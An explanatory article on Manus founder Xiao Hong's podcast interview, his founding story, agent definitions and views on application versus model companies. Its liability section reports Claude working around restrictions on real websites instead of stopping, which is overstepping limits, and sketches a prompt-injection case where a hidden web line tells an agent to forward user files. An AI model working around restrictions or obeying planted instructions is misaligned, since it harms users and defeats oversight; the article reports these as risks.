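# Xiao Hong in conversation with Zhang Xiaojun on the Business Interview podcast

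## The interview and how it spread in Chinese and English

Xiao Hong (肖弘), who uses the English name Red, is a Chinese software entrepreneur and the founder and chief executive of Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI product Manus. He comes from a small town in Ji'an, Jiangxi province, and studied software engineering in Wuhan. Before founding Butterfly Effect in 2022, he built and sold a tool for businesses on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. In February 2025, he talked for about three hours with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun for her podcast, *Business Interview*. The conversation came out in March, the week Manus launched. Writers in Chinese and English then published excerpts, several without mentioning Zhang.

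Zhang (张小珺) reports on Chinese technology, covering AI, the large internet companies, venture capital and the people who run them. She has won thirteen journalism awards, including prizes from the Society of Publishers in Asia in three consecutive years, and runs her own studio. Her podcast (商业访谈录) began in April 2022 and had reached 161 episodes by 21 October 2026, according to *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, its page in the Pod Engine podcast directory. Zhang advertises conversations of two to seven hours, so her three-hour interview with Xiao was not unusually long.

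Butterfly Effect released Manus on 6 March 2025 as an invitation-only preview, with a video of it screening résumés and analysing stocks. The company reported that Manus beat OpenAI's Deep Research, a rival product, on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) reported in *China’s Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*, published by Bloomberg, that some users were delighted while others complained of slowness, crashes and factual mistakes. Sellers reportedly asked 50,000 to 100,000 yuan for an invitation code, though ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, doubted in *Manus* that anyone had paid so much.

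Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, but the Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in April 2026. On 11 August Manus said it would separate from Meta, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that its original founders were running it independently again by early September. In Manus 2.0, released on 28 September, each agent has its own computer, email address, phone number and wallet, according to TMTPost's *Manus这次，直接冲着“人”去了*.

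A few terms come up constantly in the interview. A large language model, or model, is a system that learns from huge amounts of text and can then produce text, code and plans. Model companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, train models. Application companies build products on models, usually other companies' models. Butterfly Effect is an application company whose product, Manus, ran at launch on Anthropic's Claude and on adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

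A chatbot answers each message and waits for the next, while an agent carries out a task over many steps. The agent uses tools such as a web browser, checks the results and decides what to do next. Someone planning a trip to Japan can ask a chatbot for suggestions, or give an agent the whole job and come back later for the itinerary.

The remaining term is "wrapper", in Chinese 套壳 ("shell"), an often insulting name for a product built around someone else's model. ChinaTalk asked in its subtitle whether "a wrapper" had just beaten OpenAI and Anthropic. The label is equally relevant to Monica, Butterfly Effect's first product, a browser extension that lets people use several models on the web page they are reading. Early reports, including ChinaTalk's, sometimes also call the company "Monica".

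### The recording and its versions

The conversation appeared as a podcast episode and in a version on Tencent News. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post on 11 March 2025 (*Chinese AI agent Manus transcends chatbots, founder of start-up Butterfly Effect says*) that Xiao spoke to Tencent's news portal in February and that the interview came out "last week", between 3 and 9 March. Rai and colleagues also date the interview to February and attribute it to Tencent News. Neither report mentions Zhang, but the month, the week of publication and the subjects all match her conversation with Xiao.

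When Xiao spoke, Manus had no public users, so he was making predictions about competitors before he knew how the product would do. He did know about DeepSeek, the Chinese model company whose capable, low-cost model had startled the industry in January. By the time the public heard the interview, a launch campaign was under way, with a polished English-language video and early access for selected YouTubers. Tencent, whose portal carried the interview, was also an investor in Butterfly Effect. The setting was friendly, so Xiao's claims about his own company need checking against other sources.

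The episode seems to take its title from Xiao's line "The world is not a linear extrapolation". He adds that a founder has to become a variable that matters in the game. The line is the first entry in *Lessons from Xiao Hong of Manus AI*, an undated list of his sayings that cites Xiaoyuzhou, the Chinese podcast app that carries Zhang's show. Such a title would fit Zhang's habits. The title of her episode 154, for instance, begins with the guest and the words "3-hour interview" and then lists his themes.

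A good transcript would settle most doubts about wording. Pod Engine offers paying customers transcripts of 101 of the 161 episodes, but automatic transcripts of this show can be very poor. The one in stationlm's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录* begins in broken English about "all the human beings' history", though the conversation is in Chinese. In sozai's *Yao Shunyu*, the English subtitles for Zhang's interview with a Google DeepMind researcher open with a notice that they are AI-generated and "for reference only". Anyone who cannot follow three hours of spoken Mandarin therefore relies heavily on other people's summaries.

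Xiao and Zhang appear to have recorded only this one interview. Zhang does label return visits, such as the episode with the head of the carmaker Xpeng that traeai lists as *Second Interview with He Xiaopeng*, but no such episode with Xiao has surfaced. Xiao has continued to explain himself elsewhere, most recently in a long post on the social network Jike on 29 September 2026. In it, he pointed out that products like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork did not exist when his team made Manus, according to Wallstreetcn's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现*.

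Zhang also recorded a long interview with Xiao's co-founder Ji Yichao (季逸超), known as Peak, who is the chief scientist of Manus. It dates from December 2025, shortly before the Meta announcement, and lasted 3.5 hours according to *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026). Lin (2026), in *[TIL] A Three-Hour Interview with Ji Yichao, Chief Scientist at Manus*, rounds this down to three hours, as does AI Proem's January 2026 essay *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus. Its brains and hands*. The two interviews are easy to confuse because a "three-hour Manus interview" can mean either Xiao's or Ji's.

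Some well-known remarks came from Ji. He compared Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the fish, and Manus to a cooked dish, which depends on the cook's skill as well. He also told Zhang that Xiao's strength was being "really normal" in an industry full of obsessives.

### How the interview reached English readers

ChinaTalk's article said the models behind Manus were unclear, and a later edit noted that a co-founder had confirmed the use of Claude. Ji confirmed this publicly on Monday 10 March, so the article probably appeared within four days of the launch. It translated ten passages from Xiao's interviews, the first from "a newly published three-hour podcast". Most of the ten are about people, markets and the state of the world, with topics such as feeding talented classmates, selling abroad, living with geopolitics and the unhealthiness of office work.

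They omit his best-known theoretical claims, the "new Andy–Bill law" (his idea that application companies turn each gain in model ability into something users can feel) and game reasoning (his advice to ask how a new player's move changes what everyone else does).

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, followed up with a podcast episode, *Manus*, in which he brought in three guests to discuss what the product was, what it meant for the AI industry and who would be liable for an agent's actions. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, carried the episode and linked to the translated passages, so Xiao's words could reach policy readers who were unlikely to use a Chinese podcast app.

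The two news reports of 11 March used much less of the interview. Feng took Xiao's comparison of agents with chatbots and his remark that he had not considered building a model "from day one". The rest of the profile draws on other sources, including posts on X and Jike, a local television interview with Xiao's father, and a notice on the company's gate in Wuhan asking visitors not to disturb. Rai and colleagues gave the interview a single sentence, on Xiao's wish to compete globally and not only in China. They mentioned neither Zhang nor the three-hour length, so it reads like an ordinary press interview.

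Zhang finally gets credit in *Xiao Hong (Red)*, a 13 March summary by the blogger 立委 (2025), whose pen name is read Li Wei. He listened to the whole conversation in one sitting and wrote it up in English for Tencent Cloud's developer community. His summary is the fullest early account of the arguments in English. It covers the development from chatbots to agents, the new Andy–Bill law, a test in which the agent fast-forwarded a YouTube video without being asked, and game reasoning, but it has almost nothing on Xiao's earlier companies or on geopolitics. Li Wei admires Xiao and says that as an investor he would "back him without hesitation".

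Readers' impressions of Xiao depended a good deal on which account they read. In ChinaTalk he is a practical businessman with opinions about globalisation, "focused on profitability rather than research". In the summary by 立委 he is closer to a strategist, with a theory of why small companies can survive next to giants. Both accounts are partial, and they overlap little.

Lists of quotations came later and are the furthest removed from the recording. *Lessons from Xiao Hong of Manus AI* draws on eleven websites, from Xiaoyuzhou and the business site 36Kr to Medium, and mixes sayings in quotation marks with "key learnings" in the compiler's own words, though its footnotes give the source of each item. One footnote credits Xiao with tracing the name Manus to the Latin phrase for "mind and hand". Ji discussed the same motto in his own interview, so it is weak evidence for anything particular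 to Xiao.

It is unclear how many people heard the episode. Pod Engine shows 17 ratings for the whole show on Apple Podcasts in the United States and 33 on Spotify, but these count only people who left a rating, and they exclude Xiaoyuzhou. The launch video for Manus drew more than a million views within twenty hours, but those views reflect curiosity about the product and are weak evidence about Zhang's audience.

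### Which words are Xiao's, and from when

ChinaTalk said its selection came from "several in-depth interviews", but it linked only some of the passages to a particular one. It matters which interview a passage comes from because Xiao was selling a browser extension in January 2024 and was about to launch an agent a year later. The table shows where each passage probably comes from.

| Passage in ChinaTalk | Source as ChinaTalk gives it | Probable origin |
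|---|---|---|
| Taking talented classmates out to dinner | "newly published three-hour podcast" | Zhang's interview |
| No work on big models without business scale | Interview from January 2024 | January 2024 |
| Investors' change of mood in early 2023 | Same interview, after an ellipsis | January 2024 |
| A perfected shell is "still a big deal" | Same interview, after an ellipsis | January 2024 |
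| Choosing overseas consumers | None | Uncertain |
| Chinese founders should globalise more aggressively | "recently argued" | Probably Zhang's interview |
| Value of data from the browser extension | None | Uncertain |
| Geopolitics as an input; greed, hatred and ignorance | "a recent podcast" | Probably Zhang's interview |
| White-collar life as a detour for mankind | None | Uncertain |
| Living through rapid technological change | None | Uncertain |

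The two "probably" entries rest on circumstantial evidence. In the passage on greed and hatred, Xiao mentions having just asked DeepSeek a question, and ChinaTalk connects the passage with the film *Ne Zha 2*, which opened at the end of January 2025. Both details fit a recording made in February. The passage on globalising matches the one point Rai and colleagues took from the Tencent News version. Like a transcript, it also labels Xiao as the speaker and marks where he laughed. The passage on technological change also has a speaker label, but that is too little evidence on its own.

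A summary of the right interview may still not give Xiao's exact words, because summaries tend to turn speech into slogans. 立委 puts "Think in Terms of Game Theory, Not Logical Reasoning" in quotation marks as a heading. *Lessons from Xiao Hong of Manus AI* gives a much milder version of the advice, which is to avoid "just" logical reasoning. The example under 立委's heading is milder still, since Xiao objects there to a forecast that ignored new entrants, not to logic itself. People had reasoned that Baidu was bound to win at recommending content because it had the best algorithm engineers, and they had left out what a newcomer like ByteDance might do.

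Chinese critics have complained about the same habit in long interviews generally. In Huxiu's *所有人采访所有人，语言的泛滥和贬值* (2026), a roundtable by the culture desk of Jiemian News, one participant said that everyone now tries hard to produce a line worth clipping and forwarding, and another said that audiences pick out sentences that suit their own lives and lose the context. They were talking mostly about celebrity video podcasts, but the summary by 立委 has a similar problem. It ends with four "Golden Quotes" for entrepreneurs to hang on the wall, which are the least safe part of the summary to quote because they appear without Zhang's questions. The worked examples, such as Baidu and the YouTube test, are a better guide to what Xiao meant.

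## From WeChat tools to Manus: the founding story and what he means by an agent

The interview opens with Xiao's student days in Wuhan, when he was already making enough money to take his friends from the technology club to dinner every day at a Northeastern Chinese restaurant near the university. He advises college students to do the same for their most talented classmates, because he says it will take a Michelin-starred meal to recruit them after graduation.

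The advice fits how he worked at the time. Xiao has admitted that his academic performance was "quite poor", and ChinaTalk reports that he teamed up with more technical classmates to build tools. Feng mentions several campus products from a team Xiao led, including one that helped people choose a major.

Most of what English readers know about Xiao's earlier companies comes from press reports rather than Zhang's interview, so many of the lessons in the next few paragraphs are inferences from events rather than Xiao's own statements.

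### WeChat tools, Monica and the ByteDance offer

In 2015 Xiao started Nightingale Technology, which made Yiban Assistant (壹伴助手), a tool for managing WeChat accounts. ZhenFund, a Chinese venture fund, backed it early. In 2019 he built Weiban Assistant (微伴助手) for the business version of WeChat. A rival called WeTool shut down the following year, and its users, who needed a replacement, could switch to Weiban straight away. Sequoia Capital China and the software company Youzan offered to invest. Minglue Technology eventually bought Weiban, and ChinaTalk calls the sale Xiao's first major financial success.

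Both tools depended on a platform that Xiao didn't own. That is a risky way to build a company, but he did well by having a working product ready when the situation changed. Butterfly Effect later depended on other companies' models in much the same way.

ChinaTalk describes Monica as originally a "ChatGPT for Google" browser plugin. That can't have been Butterfly Effect's original plan, since Feng dates the company's founding to two months before ChatGPT came out. In the January 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Xiao said he had "remained cautious" about the technology in the autumn of 2022, when others were already excited about GPT-3.5.

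According to the 2024 interview, Xiao had noticed by the spring of 2023 how fast Poe was growing. Poe put many companies' models in one app, and investors could easily dismiss it as a wrapper, but Xiao decided to "embrace" the user demand. Monica added all the major models in the first half of that year, and the team then looked for further uses step by step.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly tried to buy the company for $30 million in early 2024, but Xiao refused. Feng attributes the story to the Chinese outlet Leiphone and got no immediate reply from either company. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance wanted to absorb the team and its technology into Doubao, its AI assistant. Butterfly Effect raised money at the end of that year at a valuation of nearly $100 million. The notes on Ji's interview in *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* also describe Monica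 as the source of cash flow for Manus.

Before Manus, the company also worked on an AI browser and abandoned it. Ji was a natural fit for the project because he had made a mobile browser called Mammoth as a teenager. But an agent that works inside your browser needs the same window as you do, so one of you has to wait. Running the agent on a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, avoids this conflict. GeekPark's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025), a livestream held a week after the Manus launch, pointed out a drawback of this setup, which is that someone then has to find a good way to connect the agent to the user's personal data.

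### Five product forms

Xiao places Monica and Manus in a series of AI products, which 立委 lists in his summary. The first is Jasper, a tool for writing marketing copy, and the fourth is Cursor, an AI code editor.

| Product | What the user supplies | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Jasper | Answers to set questions, such as the theme and target audience | Turns the answers into text |
| ChatGPT | A request in ordinary words, then follow-ups | Replies and waits |
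| Monica | The page already open in the browser | Reads the page and offers help, such as a summary |
| Cursor | A programming problem and the existing code | Writes and runs code to solve it |
| Manus | A goal and any files the task needs | Plans the steps, works through them while the user is away and reports back |

Suppose a shop owner wants to know what her competitors charge. Jasper could help her advertise her own prices once she had filled in the form. She could paste the competitors' prices into ChatGPT and ask for a comparison, or open each competitor's page and have Monica summarise it. With Cursor she could make a small program to collect the prices, if she knew enough to tell whether it worked. With Manus she could ask for the comparison and do something else while it worked.

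Xiao thinks each successive product does more and fits ordinary people's habits better. The claim about habits is a little too neat, because Cursor is a tool for programmers and requires more of its user than ChatGPT does. The account also serves Xiao's interests, since his own company made two of the five products.

The shop owner gives fewer instructions at each stage, but she also sees less of the work, a drawback the series leaves out. She knows where the prices came from when she pastes them in herself, but when she comes back from lunch to a finished table, she has to either trust it or check it, and checking it properly could take as long as making it.

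### The agent loop and the animals on YouTube

Feng reports that Xiao defines an agent as "more like a human being" than a chatbot because, besides thinking and answering, it interacts with its environment, collects feedback and uses that feedback as a new prompt (the input a model responds to).

An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in that most of its prompts come from the results of its own actions, such as a web page, a screenshot or an error message, rather than from a person. The model receives a task and selects an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which selects the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

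Xiao's best example comes from a development test in which the team asked the agent how many animals appeared at a particular moment in a YouTube video. The agent opened the video, fast-forwarded to that moment without being told to, examined the picture and answered. Under the definition, the screen showing the start of the video was feedback, and the model responded by choosing a quicker way to reach that moment. A developer writing a fixed script would have had to think of that step in advance.

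"You truly feel like you're creating a life," Xiao told Zhang. It's easy to see why the moment impressed the people who built the system, but it is one test, described by the maker of the product, and the summary by 立委 doesn't mention whether the agent counted the animals correctly. Fast-forwarding is also what almost anyone would do, and models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about how to use websites. The example does show that the agent could pick its own means to an end, which is a real difference from a script and doesn't require anything like life. (The comparison with the television series *Westworld* and the line about the "awakening of agents" are 立委's additions.)

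A chatbot that runs one web search is a harder case for the definition. When someone asks about tomorrow's weather in Wuhan, the chatbot sends a query and writes its answer from the results. It has acted on something outside itself, collected feedback and used that feedback as a prompt. If the definition is read literally, this chatbot is an agent, which removes most of the contrast Xiao wanted to draw.

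One way to fix the definition is to ask whether the feedback can change what the software does next. A chatbot that always searches once and then answers is following a sequence its developer chose. If it instead detects that the forecast is a week old, tries another site and stops when it has a good one, it is doing on a small scale what the YouTube agent did. It seems right that being an agent would then be a matter of degree, and that the same product might behave like one on a difficult question and not on an easy one.

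Even in its loose form, Xiao's definition excludes many products called agents, because they don't act on anything. Li Bojie, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, explained on the GeekPark livestream that many so-called agents in Chinese apps such as Doubao and Kimi were chatbots with a character description added. The user types, the model replies once, and the user types again.

Manus differs from the other products in the series by working while the user is away, but the definition of an agent doesn't require this. An agent can go through the same loop while someone watches every step.

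Xiao took the human comparison further in September 2026, when Butterfly Effect launched Cue, a personal assistant app, alongside Manus 2.0. In a Jike post quoted by the Chinese technology outlet Bianews, he wrote that a "thing" with its own phone number, email, payment method, computer and enough "intelligence" might be called a "person". He wondered whether the product should change accordingly, for instance with group chats that mix people and bots.

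The 2025 comparison was about how an agent works, whereas this one is mostly about what it owns. A phone number and a wallet give the software a much larger environment to act on, one that includes other people, but don't make it think any more like a human.

### Less structure, more intelligence

The Manus team sums up its design approach as "less structure, more intelligence". As GeekPark explains it, the fewer constraints people impose on an AI system, the more capable it can become. The livestream compared this to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular problem.

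Li gave the example of researching a stock. OpenAI's product might just search the web, while Manus would write code to fetch the latest prices from the exchange and chart them. He said earlier computer-using agents imitated an ordinary person clicking a mouse, while Manus imitated a "geek programmer". A system that can write code can handle many tasks that nobody designed a feature for.

Manus still had some structure. It began by writing a to-do list, and Li credited its multi-agent design with getting existing models to write code for problems they would otherwise only have thought about. The team at Butterfly Effect built in this structure but left open which steps a particular task needed and in what order.

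Li borrowed two terms from programming to describe two kinds of agent. A compiler translates a whole program before it runs, while an interpreter works through it during the run. "Compiled" agents, such as those built with Dify and Coze, follow a fixed workflow that a developer laid out beforehand, calling a model along the way. "Interpreted" agents, such as Manus, plan as they go. Li expected the two kinds to coexist for a long time because they suit different situations.

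Some situations suit a workflow. A company that receives a thousand invoices a month in the same format gains nothing from software that plans how to process each one from scratch. With fixed steps, the company can test every step, predict the cost and trace errors. The shop owner with a one-off question has no workflow to use, and building one would make little sense.

Cost was an objection in March 2025. GeekPark's host asked about a price of $2 per task. Li said he would gladly pay that to save half an hour of work, but that it might be too much for an ordinary person. He thought the cost could eventually fall to about two cents per task for a company with its own chips and models.

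The early evidence on quality was mixed. Li compared Manus with OpenAI's Deep Research on reports in five fields and found that Manus mostly went into less depth, which he thought was because OpenAI had trained a model specially for research. On ChinaTalk's podcast, the AI policy researcher Dean Ball described his favourite test, booking a train ticket on Amtrak's website. Manus succeeded on its first attempt, while OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, consistently failed.

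Shawn Wang, who runs the AI engineering publication Latent Space, made the best case against high autonomy on the same podcast. He said people who build agents generally thought lower levels of autonomy worked better, and he compared the successful products to lane assistance in a car. Cursor was worth $10 billion by then, while the people behind Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two early attempts at fully autonomous agents, had moved on. But he added that this was changing every month as models improved.

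As that last remark suggests, the disagreement depends on how reliably the model can plan. Structure makes up for unreliable planning, so it gets in the way once the model can plan well. Someone who was right to prefer workflows for a task in 2023 could have been wrong to prefer them two years later. The invoices are an exception, because a fixed procedure costs less and is easier to check however capable the model becomes.

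Butterfly Effect has kept to its approach. Manus 2.0 runs on a new framework called Cascade, which starts each project with a light setup and calls on specialised abilities only when the task needs them. The financial reporter 张 writes in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投* that, in the company's internal tests, Manus 2.0 used 23.2 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the previous system, finished tasks in 28.2 percent less time and cost 32 percent less to run. The tests compared it only with an older version of Manus, so they show that open-ended planning is getting cheaper but not that it has caught up with a fixed workflow on routine jobs.

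Xiao now explains the general approach by comparing his business to selling computers. He wrote on Jike that people may buy a computer mainly for work, but one that couldn't play videos or games would be rather boring.

### White-collar work as a detour

Most of the tasks in the Manus launch material, such as screening résumés and analysing stocks, are office work. Xiao says that "the white-collar lifestyle may be a detour for mankind", in a passage that ChinaTalk translated without naming the interview it came from.

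He says that over thousands of years people have rarely sat in one place doing intense mental work with little physical activity, and that this has perhaps been common only for the past hundred. He blames this way of working for the spread of diabetes and high blood pressure. If AI took over these tasks, he says, people could work fewer hours, look after their bodies and spend more time on spiritual and cultural life, as he thinks they did in the past.

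Xiao's point about sitting is reasonable, but his picture of the past is much too kind. Most people in earlier centuries did exhausting physical labour and had little time for culture. The larger gap in his argument is the step from AI taking over tasks to people working fewer hours. People who own a business, or whose employer shares the gains, might work a shorter day for the same pay, but an employee whose whole job disappears also loses their salary. Xiao's argument depends on who receives the money that agents save, and the translated passage doesn't cover this.

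The guests on ChinaTalk's podcast were less sure that much would change soon. Wang reported that a surprising number of AI engineers were worried about their jobs, though he expected people to keep wanting more, which would create new work. The writer Rohit Krishnan expected disruption but thought technical, regulatory and social barriers would prevent mass unemployment within five years. Ball was more worried that useful AI would spread too slowly. Xiao hopes people will do less of this kind of work and be healthier for it, but none of the guests expected that.

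### Error, control and liability

The available passages from Xiao's interview with Zhang do not discuss what happens when an agent makes a mistake, who controls it, who is liable for the damage or how people might misuse it. Krishnan looked for such remarks around the time of the launch and said he "could not find one thing" from Xiao on safety. The closest to a public caution came from Xiao's colleague Zhang Tao, the product partner, who wrote on Jike that Manus was "still in its infancy", referring to the product's quality.

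The omission matters because an agent, as Xiao defines it, uses feedback from its environment as its next prompt, so anyone who can write to that environment can try to give the agent instructions. A web page might contain a hidden line telling the agent to forward the user's files. Engineers call this prompt injection, and Krishnan named it as a new problem to solve. It has little effect on a chatbot that only answers questions, but it could make an agent with access to email do real harm.

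Monica's free Chrome extension had already asked for broad permission to read browser data and even to log keystrokes, ChinaTalk reported, and Xiao described the data from the extension as "critical" to standing out from competitors. A product that helps with whatever is on the screen has to see the screen, so it needs some of this access, but that doesn't settle how much data the company should keep.

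Ball said on the podcast that if Manus caused harm, a court deciding liability would have to consider the user who gave the instruction, several models from different companies, and a Chinese firm that an American plaintiff probably couldn't sue outside Beijing. He doubted that American courts would handle this well and preferred that the parties settle responsibility by contract in advance. He suggested that AI companies might come to resemble insurers, which earn money by pricing risk. Wang objected that people would still have to litigate the contracts. Contracts also do little for someone who never signed one, such as a shop that receives a false order from somebody else's agent.

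Ball also said Manus had no guardrails, which was probably part of why it outperformed its American rivals. He admitted he was going on early use and hadn't checked the company's website thoroughly. Krishnan agreed that liability would matter once companies used agents for serious work, such as when a Pfizer employee's agent helps design the wrong drug. But he thought it was too early to restrict a product people were still testing on train tickets, and he was glad somebody without a formal safety policy was showing what could be done.

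His position was easier to hold in March 2025 than it is now. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Xiao's definition doesn't distinguish this behavior from welcome initiative, such as skipping through a video without being asked, because the agent chooses its own means to an end in both cases.

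Cue has one explicit control, a spending limit that users set in advance for each agent's wallet. This caps how much money an agent can waste or a thief can trick it into paying. But Cue can also answer phone calls and take part in group chats, and a spending limit doesn't stop an agent from giving a caller private information or agreeing to something its user didn't want.

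## Application companies, model companies and timing

Xiao told Zhang that he had never considered training a large language model. He wanted to work on applications, Feng reports, because he thought that part of the industry was still immature. In the January 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he had said that he wouldn't consider big models without enough business to support them, and that he expected Chinese model services to become part of cloud computing, with the cloud companies adapting models for each customer.

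Something similar did happen to Manus, though outside China. According to Amazon's *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025), Manus runs on Amazon's cloud and uses Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies.

Ji's reason came from a painful experience at his previous start-up, where he trained his own models to extract facts from text and search by meaning. In Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, he recalls that GPT-3 and Flan-T5 made those models irrelevant "overnight". AI Proem reports that he calls the model business a lottery in which even a winner may have nothing people will pay for.

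Butterfly Effect does some training. It fine-tuned the Qwen models in Manus at launch, which means it trained existing models further for its own purposes. According to ZenML's *Context Engineering for Production AI Agents at Scale*, the company avoids doing this too early.

"Don't put application companies and model companies in opposition," Xiao says in 立委's summary. He has a business reason to be polite, since model companies are his suppliers, but the two sides do help each other. A better Claude improves Manus without any work by the Manus team in Wuhan, and each Manus task earns money for the model's supplier.

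Xiao also credited DeepSeek with unexpected benefits for application builders. 立委 doesn't list them, but the likely ones are lower prices and more choice. Feng reports that other Chinese companies hurried to release their own open-source models after DeepSeek's success. By July 2025 Xiao's colleague Zhang Tao was arguing that the best models were becoming a commodity. He said builders could use only OpenAI's models three years earlier, but could now pick any advanced model at a reasonable price. In the same conversation, published as an AI-generated transcript in Data Phoenix's *Manus vs OpenAI*, he said Manus used only Anthropic's and Google's models. That doesn't match Ji's earlier mention of Qwen, and neither man named DeepSeek as a supplier. DeepSeek may have helped Butterfly Effect mainly by putting pressure on the company's suppliers.

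### The old Andy–Bill law and the new one

The original Andy–Bill law was a joke among computer people: "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away." Andy Grove ran Intel and Bill Gates ran Microsoft. Intel made faster chips, but Microsoft's next software used up the extra speed, so a new computer often seemed no faster than the old one.

Xiao keeps the mechanism but now sees it as good for application companies. However powerful the models become, he says, these companies can turn the added ability into something users notice. For example, they can use stronger reasoning to build an agent that writes code, operates other software and plans a job.

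Software can still use up resources without giving people much in return. Manus reported in December 2025 that it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created more than 80 million virtual computers since launch, or about 1.8 million tokens per computer. The token count measures how much model input and output the product used, but not how much of it was useful.

Put as an argument, the new law has four premises:

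1. Models keep improving.
2. Users do not feel raw ability.
3. Someone must turn that ability into a product.
4. That someone can be an independent company.

Models have improved enormously since February 2025, so the main doubt is whether application companies can buy access to future improvements. Butterfly Effect can't use an improvement that a model company keeps for its own products.

ChatGPT's success tends to support Xiao's claim that users don't feel a model's raw ability. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, but the general public took little notice. When ChatGPT came out, millions of people felt the difference at once. It was little more than a text box attached to a model, but the text box was a product, though a very simple one.

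Experiencing the ability once isn't enough to keep a customer, though. Zhang Tao said users often had their first "aha moment" with Manus on an unusual task for which they couldn't find a ready solution online. They didn't have such tasks every day, so the company shifted its attention to research, documents and slides for office workers.

Turning a model into a product does take a good deal of work. Every action an agent takes adds a result to the history the model has to read, and ZenML notes that models perform worse as this history grows. Engineers therefore have to decide what the model sees at each step, which they call context engineering. Ji wrote in July 2025 that his team had rebuilt its framework for this four times. Companies also have to build more ordinary product features. After Manus added an editor for the slides it makes, about 20 percent of users worldwide changed their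 slides, compared with 40 percent in Japan.

But the company's motto is "less structure, more intelligence", and if Manus succeeds by leaving as much as possible to the model, its own contribution may shrink as models get better. Zhang Tao said the team wanted to build a "hand" for very smart models and not another brain, but a model company can build one too.

### Why an independent company?

The comparison with Intel and Microsoft is weakest on this point because OpenAI sells models to application companies and also competes with them through ChatGPT. Intel didn't sell a rival to Windows, so it needed Microsoft, and Microsoft needed Intel's chips.

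A model company that builds its own agent knows what its next model can do before anyone else, doesn't pay a supplier's profit margin, and can train the model on the jobs its product performs. It can also raise its prices or stop selling to a rival. Sacra's company profile *Manus* (2026) lists both as risks to the business.

In return, an independent company can use whichever model is best for each task. OpenAI is unlikely to send ChatGPT users to Claude, even for tasks Claude does better. Zhang Tao considered this freedom the main advantage of an application company, along with not having to spend three to six months tuning a model.

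The freedom to choose among models is worth more when several model companies trade the lead or are good at different things, because an independent product can combine their strengths. When one company is clearly ahead, everyone wants its model, and it can offer that model on better terms in its own app. The freedom also doesn't protect an application company from others like it, since they can choose from the same models.

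When asked what would protect Manus, Zhang Tao said a start-up's only protection is to work really fast, and that Manus wanted to stay about three months ahead each time competitors caught up. He didn't claim any secret technology, and the team had been explaining its methods at public meetings since a week after the launch.

This is honest, but it is a weaker claim than the new law requires. Three months is enough to win customers, and a company that keeps doing it could survive for years. But it has to succeed every time, while a large model company can fall behind for a while and stay in business.

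### Building for the next model

Xiao's rule of timing is meant to gain that lead. According to 立委, Xiao half-jokingly tells founders to predict the next model ability, build an application around it and wait for the ability to arrive. 立委 adds that Xiao succeeded this way in his first start-up. That was long before the current models, so 立委 probably means a looser version of the rule, such as having a tool ready when a platform changes.

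A simple illustration, not Xiao's own, helps explain why the rule could work. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is the success rate of a single step raised to the 20th power. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes about 36 percent of tasks. At 99 percent, it completes about 82 percent.

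| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A shop owner who gets a good price comparison from an AI product one time in three will soon go back to making comparisons herself. If the product works four times in five, and she can tell when it hasn't, she may well pay for it. One model release could therefore make a useless product useful, and a company that started building on release day would be months behind those that had started earlier.

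The calculation ignores that real agents can notice a mistake and try again. If an agent caught and repaired half of its errors, a 95 percent step would in effect become a 97.5 percent step, and the agent would complete about 60 percent of the 20-step tasks. An application company can work on error recovery without waiting for anyone else. Some failures, such as a website blocking automated visitors, have little to do with the model, and a new release may not help with them at all.

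Following the rule can be expensive if the models improve later than forecast. The company has to pay its staff while the product still fails most of the time, and if it launches anyway, the first users will remember the failures. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were built on roughly the right idea about autonomous agents in 2023, but the models weren't good enough. Butterfly Effect could afford to wait because Monica was bringing in money. A start-up with a single product and a year of funding would take a much bigger risk by following the same advice.

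If the forecast is wrong, the work may be worthless. Ji's answer is to build as little as possible that depends on a particular model. In Manus' post on context engineering, he compares progress in models to a rising tide and says he wants Manus to be the boat, "not the pillar stuck to the seabed". This approach reduces the work lost to a bad forecast, though it doesn't make the next ability easier to predict. It also lets the team ship improvements in hours instead of weeks.

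A correct forecast may not give much of a lead either, since others can make it too. Anthropic introduced an agent that controls a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025. Asplund writes in *Manus at $90M/year* that Manus was the first to combine browser control, research and 29 connections to outside tools in one product. So the basic abilities were already public when Manus launched, and the team found the right way to combine them.

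Xiao also advises people to use their "most crazy imagination" about AI and not to "short" it, which in finance means betting that something will lose value. A founder in effect shorts AI by building a product that is needed only while models stay bad at something, such as an elaborate workaround for weak planning. This is sensible advice about what to build, and Xiao was right about the direction of progress. But it doesn't follow that any particular AI company is a good investment, just as many airlines went bankrupt while air travel grew.

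### The wrapper dispute

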